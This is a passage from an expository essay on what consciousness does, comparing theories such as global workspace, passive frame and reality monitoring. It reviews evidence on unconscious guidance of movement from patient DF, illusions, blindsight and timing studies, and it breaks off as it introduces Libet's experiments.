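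Burns hurt, which is as certain as anything in this debate, and illusionists would be foolish to deny it. But the claim that the hurting involves a private and ineffable quality is a theory, and it could be false. People did not need the concept of phenomenal consciousness to know that burns hurt. *What if 'consciousness' isn't real?* (Bayne, 2026) recalls an argument by the philosopher Kathleen Wilkes that ancient Greek, Mandarin, Croatian and English before the seventeenth century had no synonym for "phenomenal consciousness". Bayne doubts whether the concept groups together things that belong together, though he is not defending illusionism here. He adds that missing words settle little, since those languages have no synonym for "quark" either.

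## Views on which consciousness has a particular job

Identity theorists say the cook's pain causes whatever the brain activity behind it causes. That leaves open what this activity can do that unconscious brain activity, such as the activity behind the reflex, cannot. Several groups of psychologists, neuroscientists and philosophers have proposed answers. They mostly accept the neural account but think some behaviour depends on the brain's conscious processing.

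These proposals are easier to test than the views in the last two sections because they compare two kinds of brain processing. If somebody claims that people need conscious processing to plan, experimenters can look for people who plan without awareness.

### Broadcasting

The psychologist Bernard Baars proposed the global workspace theory in 1988, and the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene and his colleagues later worked out how neurons might implement it. The brain has many specialised systems that work at the same time, such as those for recognising objects, moving the eyes and storing memories. Much of what one system computes never reaches the others. According to the theory, information becomes conscious when a network of long-range neurons, many of them in the frontal and parietal cortex, makes it available to all of these systems at once. The network can carry only one item at a time,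 so items compete for it. Dehaene expects the activity representing the winning item to rise suddenly and then sustain itself, which he calls ignition, while activity representing the others fades.

When the brain broadcasts information, such as the fact that a handle is hot, a cook can use it for many purposes. Information the brain does not broadcast can still have effects, such as speeding up a response, but only along existing connections. The proposed job of consciousness is therefore to let information be used flexibly.

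Suppose experimenters flash the word "referee" too briefly for anyone to see it, then ask people to complete "ref" with any word except the one flashed. To succeed, people have to combine the hidden word with an unusual instruction, so the theory predicts that they will fail. If people regularly avoided words they could not see, the theory would need major revision. Results from such tests belong with the evidence on planning.

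Broadcasting is very close to what Block calls access, but it is less clear that broadcasting a state makes it an experience. Moncoucy, Dołęga and colleagues (2025), in *The value of consciousness*, cite evidence that what people consciously see determines how they attend to it, rather than the other way round. They also quote Block's suggestion that experience may bring about the broadcast. If he is right, experience has a job, but broadcasting is an effect of experience and not what it consists of. Experimenters would struggle to tell whether broadcasting constitutes experience or results from it, because people can report only what their brains have already broadcast.

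### Settling conflicts between actions

Passive frame theory, which the psychologist Ezequiel Morsella developed with his colleagues, gives consciousness a much narrower job. Graziano and Morsella (2020), in *A New Motor Approach to Consciousness*, describe a person who holds on to a hot dish of food despite an urge to drop it. The urge to let go and the intention to save the food compete for the same muscles. Morsella thinks both can influence the choice only if they are part of the conscious field, which is everything the person is conscious of at that moment.

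Separate unconscious systems produce the contents of the conscious field, which include percepts, urges and memories. Heredia Cedillo, Lambert and Morsella (2024), in *Identifying Consciousness in Other Creatures*, compare these contents to instruments recorded on separate tracks and then mixed into one song. The contents do not alter one another, and people cannot get rid of them just by wanting to. In one experiment, volunteers learned two made-up names for each of several odd objects, seeing one name 60 times and the other 10 or 20 times. Later they looked at the objects and tried not to think of either name. The well-practised name came to mind on 52 per cent of trials and the other on 21 per cent.

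The contents can together influence the choice of action. *Insuppressible cognitions in the reflexive imagery task* explains that, on this view, an urge works as advice about what to do, not as a command. Consciousness does no reasoning or choosing of its own. Graziano and Morsella liken it to a car's window, which does nothing but is essential to the driver. The theory also differs from the workspace theory in that the contents reach only the systems that control the skeletal muscles, which people can move at will. Morsella, Godwin and colleagues, in *Passive frame theory*, accept the odd consequence that one conscious thought never directly leads to another.

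The theory predicts which conflicts people feel. When a film shows a mouth saying one syllable and the soundtrack plays another, people often hear a third, and they never feel a conflict between what they see and what they hear. They also don't feel the workings of the pupil or the gut, which smooth muscle controls. But swimmers who hold their breath do feel a conflict between holding it and breathing, and practice does not make the feeling go away. Evidence that people felt a conflict involving only smooth muscle would count against the theory, as would a case of somebody holding on to a hot dish for good reasons without being aware of any urge to drop it.

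Some experiments fit these predictions. *The inevitable contrast* (Morsella and Poehlman, 2013) describes studies in which people rate, from 1 to 8, how strong an urge they had to make a mistake. In one task, they press one button for S or M and another for P or H, ignoring any letters on either side. A P surrounded by S's interferes more than an M surrounded by S's. Both look different from their neighbours, but only the P requires a different button. So the urge to err that people feel seems to come more from a conflict between actions than from a mismatch between shapes.

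These ratings show that people feel such conflicts, but they don't show that the feeling helps to settle them. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* (2026) points out that the basal ganglia can release one action and inhibit its competitors without conscious access. It describes the support for this family of theories as mainly taxonomic, meaning that researchers have sorted conflicts into those people feel and those they don't. Morsella and Poehlman themselves report that neurons in the motor cortex code for the rejected action as well as the chosen one, apparently without affecting what people are aware of doing.

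Morsella can reply that consciousness is necessary only when a choice has to take the whole situation into account. He points to anarchic hand syndrome, in which a person's hand may skilfully undo a button or grab someone else's belongings without the person intending it. On his view, this is how an action should look when it is cut off from its context. But the brain damage that causes the syndrome may disconnect the hand from the relevant information as well as from consciousness, so the cases don't show which loss explains the behaviour.

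### Open-ended learning

In *The Evolution of the Sensitive Soul* (2019), Simona Ginsburg and Eva Jablonka connect consciousness with a demanding kind of learning they call unlimited associative learning. An animal that has it can learn the value of new combinations of features or actions, build further learning on the result, and revise what it has learned when circumstances change.

The cook needs to learn, for instance, that a steel handle is dangerous when the pan has just come out of the oven. The handle alone and standing at the oven are both harmless, so each has a value of 0. A learner that adds the values of separate features will also give the two together a value of 0, when the right value is −10. To get it right, the learner has to give the combination its own value. The cook may also have to connect a cue with a burn that comes some time later, or stop avoiding the handle after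 replacing it with a cool one.

Ginsburg and Jablonka treat this ability as a marker of consciousness. An animal that learns in this way must be able to tell complex stimuli apart, hold them in memory, evaluate and re-evaluate them, and make the important ones widely available in the brain. They argue that a brain that does all of this together is conscious in at least a minimal sense. Candidates for this kind of learning include most vertebrates, some insects, and the octopus and its relatives, which would place the origin of consciousness in the Cambrian period, more than 500 million years ago.

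If the theory is right, people should be unable to learn about such combinations from stimuli they are unaware of, though they might learn simpler associations. If they could learn the combinations without awareness, this kind of learning would be a poor marker of consciousness. A more basic objection is that having all the abilities on the list may not be enough for experience. Moncoucy and colleagues think the abilities are probably all necessary for consciousness but doubt that they are sufficient. They would have to be sufficient for us to infer from an animal's learning that it is conscious.

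### Telling the world from the plan

When the cook imagines dropping the pan, the cook should not see it fall. This is a problem because the brain uses some of the same circuits to see and to imagine. Stephen Fleming and Matthias Michel think conscious vision evolved as part of the solution. In their theory, a monitoring system checks which visual signals reliably reflect the world at that moment, and these become conscious. In *Evolution, time, and the observer*, Browning and Veit criticise the theory in other respects but find the case for connecting consciousness with this "reality monitoring" compelling.

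The monitoring system also helps determine when the brain has enough evidence to plan. An animal that acts on a first glance may plan badly, but it can't act if it never stops looking. Fleming and Michel think the brain gathers evidence until its picture of the scene is reliable enough, then holds that picture steady for a moment while it runs through possible actions. The cook consciously sees the pan, the oven and the drawer. The rapid trial runs between them are mostly unconscious, which is consistent with Wittkuhn and colleagues' finding that replay was unrelated to whether people could describe the sequence they had seen.

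Fleming and Michel read the evidence as showing that conscious vision can lag behind events by up to 450 milliseconds, though the evidence on timing bears mainly on whether movements can be guided without awareness. Such a delay would make conscious vision useless for urgent reactions, and useful only to animals that see things well before they have to react. A beam of bluish light loses 63 per cent of its strength over about 24 metres in clear ocean water, 2 to 7 metres in coastal or fresh water, and more than 25 kilometres in air. Vertebrates that moved onto land nearly 400 million years ago could therefore see roughly a hundred times further. Fleming and Michel conclude that conscious vision probably evolved after that move and that most fish lack it.

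Part of the argument comes from a simulation in *Spatial planning with long visual range benefits escape from visual predators* (Mugan and MacIver, 2020). A simulated prey animal had to reach safety on a grid while a predator chased it. Some prey planned by searching through a tree of possible moves by both animals before each move. The search covered up to 5,000 states, enough to look about six moves ahead when the shortest route took fourteen. Other prey acted out of habit. They picked a route that had worked before, favouring better ones, and followed it to the end whatever the predator did.

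In open grids meant to resemble midwater, prey that could see further survived more often, but habit worked as well as planning at every visual range. Mugan and MacIver then added obstacles to make 200 layouts resembling land. Planning clearly beat habit only with a moderate amount of clutter, where prey could hide behind obstacles and change direction according to where the predator went. Even with moderate clutter, prey that planned with a short view did no better than prey that relied on habit with a long view. When the researchers compared the gaps in their layouts with those in real habitats, the layouts that favoured planning resembled savannas, while those resembling coastal waters or coral reefs gave it no significant advantage.

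This is decent evidence that planning helps in a patchy landscape with a long view, but two features of the simulation favour that result. The planning prey knew the whole map and had an accurate model of how the predator chose its moves, and the habit prey could not react to the predator once they had set off. A model-free animal of the kind described earlier could do better than the habit prey by storing a separate value for each combination of its own position and the predator's. The result for reefs also fits poorly with Fleming and Michel's suggestion that reef fish may be among the exceptions that do plan. The simulation does not model consciousness, so it supports their theory only if planning requires conscious vision.

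Many of the commentaries published with the theory in June 2026 objected to its claims about fish. Allen, in *Fish see further than you might think*, argues that what matters to fish is far enough away to fall outside a 450-millisecond lag. Mugan and MacIver's own estimate that an aquatic animal has around a second to make a decision supports him. That leaves little time to plan, but it is more than twice the lag. Browning and Veit add that fish do many things without hurrying, such as moving between feeding places, finding shelter and dealing with one another. Fish can also hear, smell and sense vibrations or electric fields, often over longer distances than they can see, and they may need to check those signals against reality too. Jablonka and Englander, in *Conscious vision in fish*, conclude from what is known of fish cognition and evolution that most fish probably see consciously.

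Arstila and Railo, in *Too slow to see*, dispute the lag, arguing that conscious vision can emerge at around 200 milliseconds, early enough to guide some behaviour. In their reply, Fleming and Michel still defended the range of an animal's senses as a useful constraint on theories of consciousness.

The objections seem strong enough to cast doubt on the claim that conscious vision began with the move onto land. They are less of a problem for the idea that conscious vision marks out a stable picture of the world for planning. That idea also leads to predictions about people, for example that replay should start only once a person is confident enough about what is there, and that the brain should gather evidence for longer when the view is poor. Claims about which animals are conscious are much harder to check. Mazor warns in *Consciousness science as a marketplace of rationalizations* that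 predictions about other beings' experience are often untestable, which makes it easier for researchers to end up with theories that suit them.

### Pleasure and pain as goals

Moncoucy and colleagues give the job to feelings themselves, above all to pleasure and pain. Animals can't measure how much an action will help them survive and reproduce, so evolution has given them feelings that roughly track this, such as the pleasant taste of sugar and the pain of a burn. On this view, the reflex saves the cook's hand, but the unpleasantness of the pain gives the rest of the brain a reason to avoid the handle in future. Feelings also put different goods and harms on one scale, which allows trade-offs. Rats, for example, will put up with cold to get tastier food.

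Newen and Montemayor (2025), in *Three types of phenomenal consciousness and their functional roles*, have a similar view of what pain adds once the hand has left the stove. The hand keeps hurting, so the person avoids using it while it heals. Pain also works as a general alarm for many kinds of damage, and a single painful experience can be enough for someone to learn from it. They think this basic alarm does not need the cortex. In one study they cite, researchers woke anaesthetised macaques by electrically stimulating part of the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain. The monkeys responded to painful stimuli but couldn't do tasks that needed focused attention, and they became unresponsive again when the stimulation stopped. This suggests that responsiveness to harm can return without focused attention, though the monkeys couldn't report whether they felt pain.

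The most direct evidence that unpleasantness matters comes from pain asymbolia, a rare condition that usually follows damage to the insular cortex or nearby areas. People with asymbolia can tell where they are being hurt, but they don't mind. They show no distress and don't try to stop the harm, even when it could injure them permanently. Some people who have had surgery on the anterior cingulate cortex to relieve chronic pain likewise say they still feel the pain but no longer care about it. Moncoucy and colleagues infer that detecting damage is not enough to make people protect themselves, and that the unpleasantness of pain motivates them to do so.

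People with asymbolia can locate a pain without minding it, and this puts them in danger. As with people born unable to feel pain, though, the damage affects more than the feeling, so asymbolia doesn't show that the feeling itself normally protects people. The philosopher Colin Klein has also argued that the patients may feel normal pain but have lost a general concern for their bodies, since some of them ignore threatening gestures too. If he is right, pain motivates people only if they have that concern.

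Moncoucy and colleagues add that people have come to pursue feelings for their own sake. People eat far more sugar than is good for them because they enjoy it, and jump off cliffs with parachutes for the thrill. They want the sweetness or the excitement, not the activity of their opioid receptors. Moncoucy and colleagues take this as evidence that experience is not a mere by-product.

The argument is weaker than it looks. In the learning equation described earlier, if *r* is high for sugar, the learner will seek out sugar however unhealthy it is, whether or not the learner feels anything. Moncoucy and colleagues would say that such a learner does not care about sugar as people do. That may well be true, but overeating alone doesn't show it. An identity theorist could add that the sweetness people want is itself some of the brain activity, described differently.

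### Where the theories disagree

The theories assign conscious processing to different parts of learning, planning and movement.

| Theory | Learning | Planning | Movement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Global workspace | Needed to use what is learned in new ways | Needed to combine information flexibly | Not needed for automatic responses |
| Passive frame | No special role | Only lets imagined options influence the choice of action | Needed to settle conflicts between skeletal actions, not to carry them out |
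| Unlimited associative learning | Needed for new combinations, not for the simplest associations | Draws on this kind of learning | Not needed for reflexes |
| Reality monitoring | Not needed for habits | Needed for the picture of the world, not for the trial runs | Not needed for fast, visually guided movement |
| Felt value | Needed even for simple learning from reward | Supplies goals and trade-offs | Not needed for reflexes |

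Some experiments could therefore count against one theory and not another. If people learned from rewards which of two shapes to choose without ever being aware of the shapes, this would be evidence against Moncoucy and colleagues' view that even such simple learning needs awareness. Ginsburg and Jablonka could accept the result because a single shape is not a new combination. If people could plan around an obstacle they were unaware of, this would be evidence against both the workspace and reality monitoring theories. It would be evidence against passive frame theory only if the obstacle also changed which of two conflicting actions people chose.

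In *Silver bullets and sensory horizons*, Herzog and Doerig object that unconscious systems could carry out all the functions the reality monitoring theory assigns to consciousness, which might leave consciousness with no effects. The same objection applies to the other theories, since an engineer could presumably build a device that broadcasts information or settles conflicts without feeling anything.

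Moncoucy and colleagues concede that a zombie, or perhaps some other species, could do everything they describe without experience. They claim that in creatures with our evolutionary history, these abilities came to depend on feeling. This is a reasonable way to talk about biological functions, since the heart's function is to pump blood even though a machine can do it. But surgeons can watch a heart pump, whereas nobody has yet shown that the feeling, and not just the processing that accompanies it, has the effects these theories describe.

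## Whether movements can be guided without awareness

Several of the theories just described exempt skilled movement from their claims about consciousness. Fleming and Michel, for instance, think that fast movements guided by sight rely on unconscious vision. The cook's reflex is poor evidence for this because nobody chooses a reflex. Reaching for the pan is a better test because the cook does it intentionally and has to fit the hand to the handle's width and angle. Experimenters have tried to find out whether people must be aware of the width and angle to do this accurately.

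### Patient DF

In 1988, a 34-year-old woman known to researchers as DF nearly died of carbon monoxide poisoning from a badly vented water heater. Afterwards, she could no longer recognise everyday objects, or even her husband, by sight. She still saw colours and textures fairly well but had trouble with shapes. According to *The Two Visual Systems Hypothesis* (Whitwell, Milner and Goodale, 2014), she could not tell a square block of wood from an oblong one. Neurologists call this condition visual form agnosia.

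Yet DF was good at handling things. If an examiner held up a pencil, she could not say which way it was tilted, but she turned her hand correctly to take it. *Perception and action in 'visual form agnosia'*, by Milner, Perrett and colleagues, was the first published study of this ability. In one test, the experimenters set a large slot in an upright disc at a different angle on each trial. DF's reports of the angle bore little or no relation to the real one. When asked to post a card through the slot, she did it without difficulty, and her hand began to turn the right way as soon as it left the starting position.

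In *A neurological dissociation between perceiving objects and grasping them*, Goodale, Milner and colleagues (1991) found the same split with blocks of different widths. All the blocks had the same surface area, so DF could not tell them apart by overall size. When she tried to show a block's width by opening her finger and thumb, the gap was unrelated to its width. But when she reached to pick the block up, the gap matched its width well before she touched it, as it does in other people.

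DF's brain scans showed damage on both sides to an area that responds to the shapes of objects. This area belongs to the ventral stream, a set of pathways running from the primary visual cortex down into the temporal lobe. A second set, the dorsal stream, runs up into the parietal lobe. In 1992, Goodale and Milner proposed that the ventral stream supplies conscious perception and recognition, while the dorsal stream guides movements as they happen. A patient called RV, who has damage to both parietal lobes, has roughly the opposite problem to DF. She can tell irregular, pebble-like shapes apart but puts her fingers in the wrong places when she picks them up, so that they often slip. DF places her fingers well on the same shapes but cannot tell them apart.

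DF's skill has narrow limits. In *How do the two visual streams interact with each other?*, Milner (2017) describes a test in which she had to post a T-shaped object through a T-shaped hole. She succeeded on about half of the trials, and on the others she was nearly always out by about 90 degrees, as though her hand could follow one edge of the T but not combine two. Delay affects her even more. When experimenters show her a block, remove it and ask her to reach as if it were still there, her grip no longer reflects its width after only two seconds, while other people's still does after thirty. Poor memory doesn't explain this, since she opens her hand wider for an imaginary orange than for an imaginary strawberry. The dorsal stream seems to work from what is in front of the eyes at the time, and anything more seems to require a percept that DF never had.

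Evidence from people without brain damage gives this some support. Researchers used magnetic pulses to disrupt either the dorsal area most involved in grasping or the ventral area that DF has lost. Pulses to the dorsal area impaired both immediate and delayed grasping, but pulses to the ventral area impaired only delayed grasping.

### Does DF rely on touch?

DF touched the block at the end of every grasp, but she got no such feedback when she estimated its width. In *No dissociation between perception and action in patient DF when haptic feedback is withdrawn*, Schenk (2012) suspected that this explained the difference between her grasping and her estimates. He had DF reach for a cylinder she saw in a mirror, and placed either a real cylinder or nothing where the reflected one appeared to be. Her grip was normal when there was a cylinder to feel, but when there was none, it no longer matched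 the cylinder she saw. Schenk concluded that DF uses touch to make up for poor vision of size, and that her grasping does not show a separate, intact visual system for action.

Whitwell, Milner and colleagues repeated the test in *DF's Visual Brain in Action*, but this time DF grasped the same hidden cylinder on every trial while the width of the one she saw in the mirror varied. Touch therefore gave her no information about the width she saw. Her grip still followed the visible width, about as well as other people's did. The researchers also let her handle each object straight after estimating its width. This did not improve her estimates, as it should have if Schenk was right.

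These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that touch supplies the missing information about size. But Schenk's result still needs an explanation. Whitwell and colleagues propose that the dorsal stream takes control only if the hand touches something at the end of the movement, and that people who reach for a reflection with nothing behind it are miming. Mimed grasps look different from real ones even in healthy people. This is plausible, but nobody had thought the theory needed this condition until DF failed the test.

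DF's grasping isn't perfect, and her dorsal stream is damaged on both sides. The damage seems to have grown over the years, and she reaches badly for things at the edge of her vision. When another group compared her with 20 people her age, she was slightly but significantly worse at posting the card. Across two decades of studies with blocks, her grip followed their width somewhat less closely than other people's. Her estimates of the width stayed at chance throughout, so the gap between what she can do and what she can report is still very large. *Still holding after all these years* (2019) reaches the same conclusion.

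DF lacks awareness of shape, but she knows there is a block in front of her, sees its colour and decides to pick it up. Her case is good evidence that an object's width can guide a person's hand even if the person can't report it, but it doesn't show that she could have reached for the block if she had been unaware of it altogether.

### Grasping illusions

If healthy people also have two visual systems, an illusion might affect their judgement without affecting their grasp. In the Ebbinghaus illusion, a disc surrounded by large circles looks smaller than an identical disc surrounded by small ones. In 1995, Salvatore Aglioti, Joseph DeSouza and Melvyn Goodale built the display with thin discs that people could pick up. The disc among large circles had to be about 2.5 millimetres wider to look the same size as the other. How far people opened their fingers depended mostly on the disc's real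 size, and the illusion affected this less than it affected their judgements.

This became one of the best-known arguments for two visual systems, but the comparison wasn't quite fair. The judgement required comparing two discs, each in misleading surroundings, while grasping involved only one. Volker Franz and his colleagues reported in 2000 that when both tasks involved a single disc, the illusion affected the grip and the judgement about equally. Defenders of the two-systems view replied that the fingers might be avoiding the surrounding circles as if they were obstacles, which would change the grip in a way that only looks like an effect of the illusion.

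Kopiske and colleagues tested that reply in 2016 with 144 participants across four laboratories. They repeated the earlier experiments behind the obstacle explanation and added new conditions. The illusion did affect grasping, and obstacle avoidance could not account for the effect. Their evidence is much stronger than the original study's, so the Ebbinghaus illusion no longer supports the claim that an object's true size guides the hand.

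The hollow mask is better evidence for that claim. The inside of a well-lit mask looks like an ordinary face bulging towards the viewer, even to people who know about the illusion. In 2006, Króliczak and colleagues stuck small targets on such a mask and asked people to flick them off. The participants' fingers went to where the targets really were, although they saw them somewhere else. The illusion makes a nose that points away from the viewer seem to point forwards, so it should have produced a large error. A small bias in the measurements would therefore not explain the result.

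Other illusions affect movements, and not always through the ventral stream. De la Malla, Brenner and colleagues (2019), in *A visual illusion that influences perception and action through the dorsal pathway*, tested a man who cannot identify objects because of extensive ventral damage on both sides, but who could still judge how fast something was approaching. A motion illusion misled both his judgements and his attempts to intercept the object, as much as it misled other people's. So the dorsal stream probably contributes to what people can report as well as to what they do, and vision for perception and vision for action are less separate than Goodale and Milner first proposed.

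Even when an illusion makes people misjudge an object's size or position without affecting their reach, they are still aware of the object. These experiments show that movement can draw on information that differs from what people consciously see, but they do not show that people can guide movements without consciously seeing the object.

### Corrections that people do not notice

Corrections during a reach come closer to guidance without awareness. People notice very little during the rapid eye movement they make to look at a new target. In 1986, Goodale, Denis Pélisson and Claude Prablanc moved the target a short distance while people's eyes were on their way to it. The participants never noticed the jump, and when they had to guess whether there had been one, they did no better than chance. Their hands still went to the new position without stopping and starting again, and the reach took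 no longer than an ordinary reach to a target at that distance.

People do notice larger jumps, but late. In 1991, Umberto Castiello, Yves Paulignan and Marc Jeannerod had people reach for whichever of three rods lit up. On a fifth of the trials, the light switched to another rod just as the hand set off. The hand began to change course after about 100 milliseconds, but participants called out that they had noticed the switch only after about 420 milliseconds. Part of that time went on producing the sound, as with the button presses in the pain experiments, so awareness came earlier than the call. But it would have had to come more than 300 milliseconds earlier to guide the start of the correction.

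Such corrections can go against a person's intentions. Laure Pisella and colleagues (2000) told people to stop moving if the target jumped. On some trials the hand swerved towards the new position before they could stop it. A patient with damage to both parietal lobes did not make these fast corrections, which fits the idea that the dorsal stream produces them.

People can also be unaware of their own corrections. In a 1998 study by Pierre Fourneret and Jeannerod, people drew a line towards a target without seeing their hand, while a computer displayed the line tilted by up to 10 degrees. They compensated by steering the other way, but when asked afterwards which way their hand had gone, they mostly indicated a direction close to straight ahead.

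These results are the hardest to dismiss of all the evidence on movement, because the 1986 experiment used healthy people, a forced choice and an everyday action, and didn't depend on a single patient or on comparing two different tasks. But its scope is limited, because the participants saw the target before and after it moved, had chosen to reach for it, and missed only the jump itself.

### Blindsight

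People with blindsight may be unaware of the object itself, yet some can still reach for things in their blind area. Whitwell and colleagues tested a young woman with damage on one side of the brain whose grip matched the width of objects she said she could not see. Like DF, she could do this only if she reached immediately. Visual signals can reach the parietal lobe by routes that bypass the primary visual cortex, including one through the midbrain, and these routes probably guide movement in people with undamaged brains too.

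The philosopher Ian Phillips argued in 2021 that blindsight is degraded conscious vision. A patient who sees something very faint, and quite unlike normal sight, may say "nothing" because it hardly seems to count as seeing. Such caution alone could lead a patient to deny seeing most flashes and still guess well about them. Suppose that a patient's sensitivity in the blind area is a *d′* of 1. Asked which of two moments contained a flash, the patient will be right about 76 per cent of the time. Asked whether a flash occurred, the same patient will say yes on only about 7 per cent of the trials with a flash, if they say yes only to signals so strong that noise alone would produce them in about one in 160 blank trials.

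Some patients fit this description. GY, the most studied of them, sometimes said he was aware of fast-moving things in his blind field and compared the experience to a shadow. In 2008, Morten Overgaard and colleagues tested a patient, GR, who seemed to have blindsight when she could answer only "seen" or "not seen". On a four-step scale, her accuracy rose with how clearly she reported seeing the stimulus, as it does in ordinary vision.

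There is also evidence against the sceptic. If GY were merely cautious, his sensitivity should be the same however experimenters tested it. In 1997, Paul Azzopardi and Alan Cowey measured it with methods that separate sensitivity from caution. GY was significantly more sensitive when he chose between two intervals than when he answered yes or no, while ordinary observers looking at very faint targets showed no such difference. This doesn't quite refute the sceptic, because a person whose standard for saying yes drifts from trial to trial will also do worse on the yes-or-no test. Matthias Michel and Hakwan Lau, replying to Phillips in 2021, granted that some patients have some awareness of some stimuli, but maintained that this awareness is often much poorer than the patients' visual sensitivity would suggest, and that this makes blindsight interesting.

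Michel and Lau's version seems safer, and it still matters for movement. If a patient's hand opens to the right width for an object the patient sees as at most a vague shadow, that visual experience probably doesn't determine how wide the hand opens. But blindsight doesn't establish that anyone reaches accurately for things they don't experience at all.

### How soon people see

Fleming and Michel argue that conscious vision is too slow to guide fast movements. Their main evidence is postdiction, in which a later stimulus changes how people see an earlier one, and their case does not depend on evidence from patients.

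In the experiment they rely on most, by Leila Drissi-Daoudi, Adrien Doerig and Michael Herzog (2019), people watched a rapid series of line pairs that seemed to stream outwards across a screen. Each pair was two short vertical lines, one above the other. In the first pair, the lower line was slightly to the left or right of the upper one, and in the others the two lines were aligned. The whole stream looked shifted, and people reported the direction of the shift correctly about 75 per cent of the time. When the experimenters shifted a later pair in the opposite direction, the two shifts cancelled out, the whole stream looked straight, and people's guesses about the first pair fell to chance. This happened even when the two pairs were up to 450 milliseconds apart.

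The cancelling stopped at a fixed time after the stream began. When the first shift came 100 milliseconds into the stream, an opposite shift 450 milliseconds later did not cancel it, although the gap was the same as in pairs that did cancel. The brain seems to collect information for up to about 450 milliseconds and then deliver a single result. Fleming and Michel infer that people were not conscious of the first shift until this period ended, since otherwise the opposite shift would have come too late to remove it. From this and other postdictive effects, they conclude that people generally don't see something consciously until at least 350 milliseconds after it appears. They accept that the time varies and that 450 milliseconds may be an extreme.

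A baseball thrown at 100 miles an hour reaches the batter in about 375 milliseconds. If conscious vision lags by 350 milliseconds, then when the bat meets the ball, the batter is seeing it about a metre out of the pitcher's hand. Batters don't notice any such delay. Fleming and Michel answer that an experience can represent two events as simultaneous without occurring at the same time as either, so the batter's experience of hitting the ball as it arrives could come a third of a second after the hit. This answer is coherent, and it means that introspection can't settle how slow conscious vision is. On their view, unconscious vision guides the swing.

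Fleming and Michel's opponents can accept the result of the line experiment but reject their inference from it. Perhaps people do experience the first shift but lose it before they can report it. Fleming and Michel object that anyone could then say the same of ordinary masking, where a mask 70 milliseconds after a target makes it invisible and most researchers agree that nobody saw it. In the line experiment, participants only had to attend to the lines, and they could not report the first shift even when the experimenters explained the trick and told them to concentrate on the first pair.

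In a commentary published with Fleming and Michel's article in June 2026, Phillips rejects the assumption that there is one moment at which a thing becomes conscious. People detect that something is there, or is moving, before they can tell its finer features, so awareness might come quickly in a partial and unsettled form that the brain might then fill in and revise. He adds that this early version may be briefly available for use. In 1999, Joel Lachter and Frank Durgin found that people were much better at telling apart displays with and without a masked target when they had to answer quickly than when they answered slowly, as if the information had been available and then lost. Fleming and Michel would say that the quick answers drew on unconscious vision, but Phillips points out that this is exactly what is in dispute.

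The two sides also disagree about a 1995 experiment by Cowan and Greenspahn. A target flashed on the left and then, a tenth of a second later, on the right, so it seemed to move across. People pressed a button as soon as it passed the midpoint or, in another condition, reached the end. If they first saw the target at the end and only then filled in the motion, they should have responded faster to the end. Their times were the same, which Fleming and Michel take as a sign that the whole episode reached awareness at once. Phillips thinks people could have become aware of the second target and of motion at the same moment, though not yet of a path, which would also produce equal times.

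Arstila and Railo object that postdictive effects are rare and make a weak basis for a claim about vision in general. Their own figure of about 200 milliseconds rests partly on people's reports. In an experiment by Railo and two colleagues, people pressed a button as soon as they consciously saw a target, held back if they did not, and then rated how well they had seen it. They could report seeing it in just over 200 milliseconds, including the time it took to press the button. This counts against a minimum of 350 milliseconds but isn't decisive, because an unconscious signal could have started the press before people became aware of the target. However, the experimenters checked that people rarely pressed for targets they had not seen.

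In their reply to the commentaries, Fleming and Michel treated the idea of early, revisable awareness as an extension of the objection that experience comes before access, and they continued to defend the link between postdiction, consciousness and planning. Turner, Hogendoorn and Gwilliams consider it premature to infer a delay of 350 to 450 milliseconds, since both fast and slow models can explain the findings. *Sequential neural dynamics underlie unconscious integration and conscious perception of visual stimuli* partly supports Fleming and Michel, with evidence from brain activity of a long unconscious stage during the line task. But the length of that stage varied even within the task, and it may have been long partly because people were following motion. Herzog and Doerig, who ran the original experiment with Drissi-Daoudi, are unconvinced by the theory that Fleming and Michel built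 on it.

The line experiment shows that people's final view of a fine detail can take almost half a second to settle. A batter doesn't need such detail, and the ball's position and motion may reach awareness much sooner. If they do so at 200 milliseconds, the ball is just over halfway to the plate, and a swing of about 150 milliseconds leaves perhaps 25 milliseconds to spare. Conscious vision could then help the batter decide whether to swing, but it would be too late to start a correction like the ones in Castiello's experiment, which began after 100 milliseconds.

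### Whether consciousness controls action

*Dancing in the Dark* (2013), by the psychologist Bernhard Hommel, makes the strongest claim, that consciousness has no role in controlling action. Hommel had earlier described much deliberate behaviour as a "prepared reflex". People decide in advance how they will respond to an event, and when it happens they respond without deciding again. Many of the experiments have this form. The participants agreed to reach for whichever rod lit up, and after that the light was enough to start the reach and redirect it. A batter who has decided to swing at anything low and fast is in a similar position.

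The philosopher Joshua Shepherd accepts that unconscious processes contribute a great deal to action, but in *Conscious Control over Action* (2015) he argued that people have exaggerated the threat this poses to conscious control. Controlling an action includes having an intention, starting and stopping, and keeping the movement in line with what one is trying to do, as well as steering the hand through its last few centimetres. He later argued that conscious visual experience helps to control action in some circumstances. He also proposed that the brain activity behind the experience of trying to do something is the same activity that constitutes the trying. If he is right, the experience can't be a mere by-product of the effort, though an epiphenomenalist would deny that the two are identical.

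The experiments support Hommel on the steering of the hand. People can open their fingers to a width they can't report, and they can follow a target whose movement they never noticed. The experiments don't support him on action control as a whole, because in nearly all of them people were aware of the target, understood the instructions and decided to move. Guidance without awareness is also limited in DF, who doesn't consciously perceive shape. She can't grasp an object she saw two seconds ago, and she gets a T-shaped object through its hole only half the time.

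Hommel could answer that DF lost the ventral stream's processing along with awareness, and that she fails at delayed or complicated grasping because of the lost processing. The same doubt arose over the blindsight patient who doesn't reach for the glass of water. DF's failures therefore don't prove that such grasping depends on awareness, and her successes don't prove that awareness does nothing for other people. Most likely, consciously seeing the handle helps the cook choose it and decide on the cloth, but once the arm is moving, the width and angle of the fingers are set by signals the cook may never become aware of.

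## Whether conscious decisions come too late to cause movements

The experiments on reaching and grasping mostly tested movements that people had already decided to make. The physiologist Benjamin Libet studied the decision itself. His results are still the best-known evidence that conscious intentions do not start movements.

### Libet's clock

In 1965, Hans Helmut Kornhuber and Lüder Deecke found that a slow change in voltage over the top of the head, called the readiness potential, comes before movements that people make at times of their own choosing. Researchers record it with electrodes on the scalp (EEG). Because the brain's other activity is about ten times stronger in these recordings, they line up the recordings of many movements at the moment the muscle becomes active and average them.

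Libet, Gleason and colleagues (1983), in *Time of conscious intention to act*, compared the timing of this potential with the moment people become aware of wanting to move. Participants watched a spot of light circle a clock face once every 2.56 seconds and flicked a wrist whenever they felt like it. After each flick, they said where the spot had been when they first noticed the urge to move. The researchers averaged the recordings over sets of 40 flicks.

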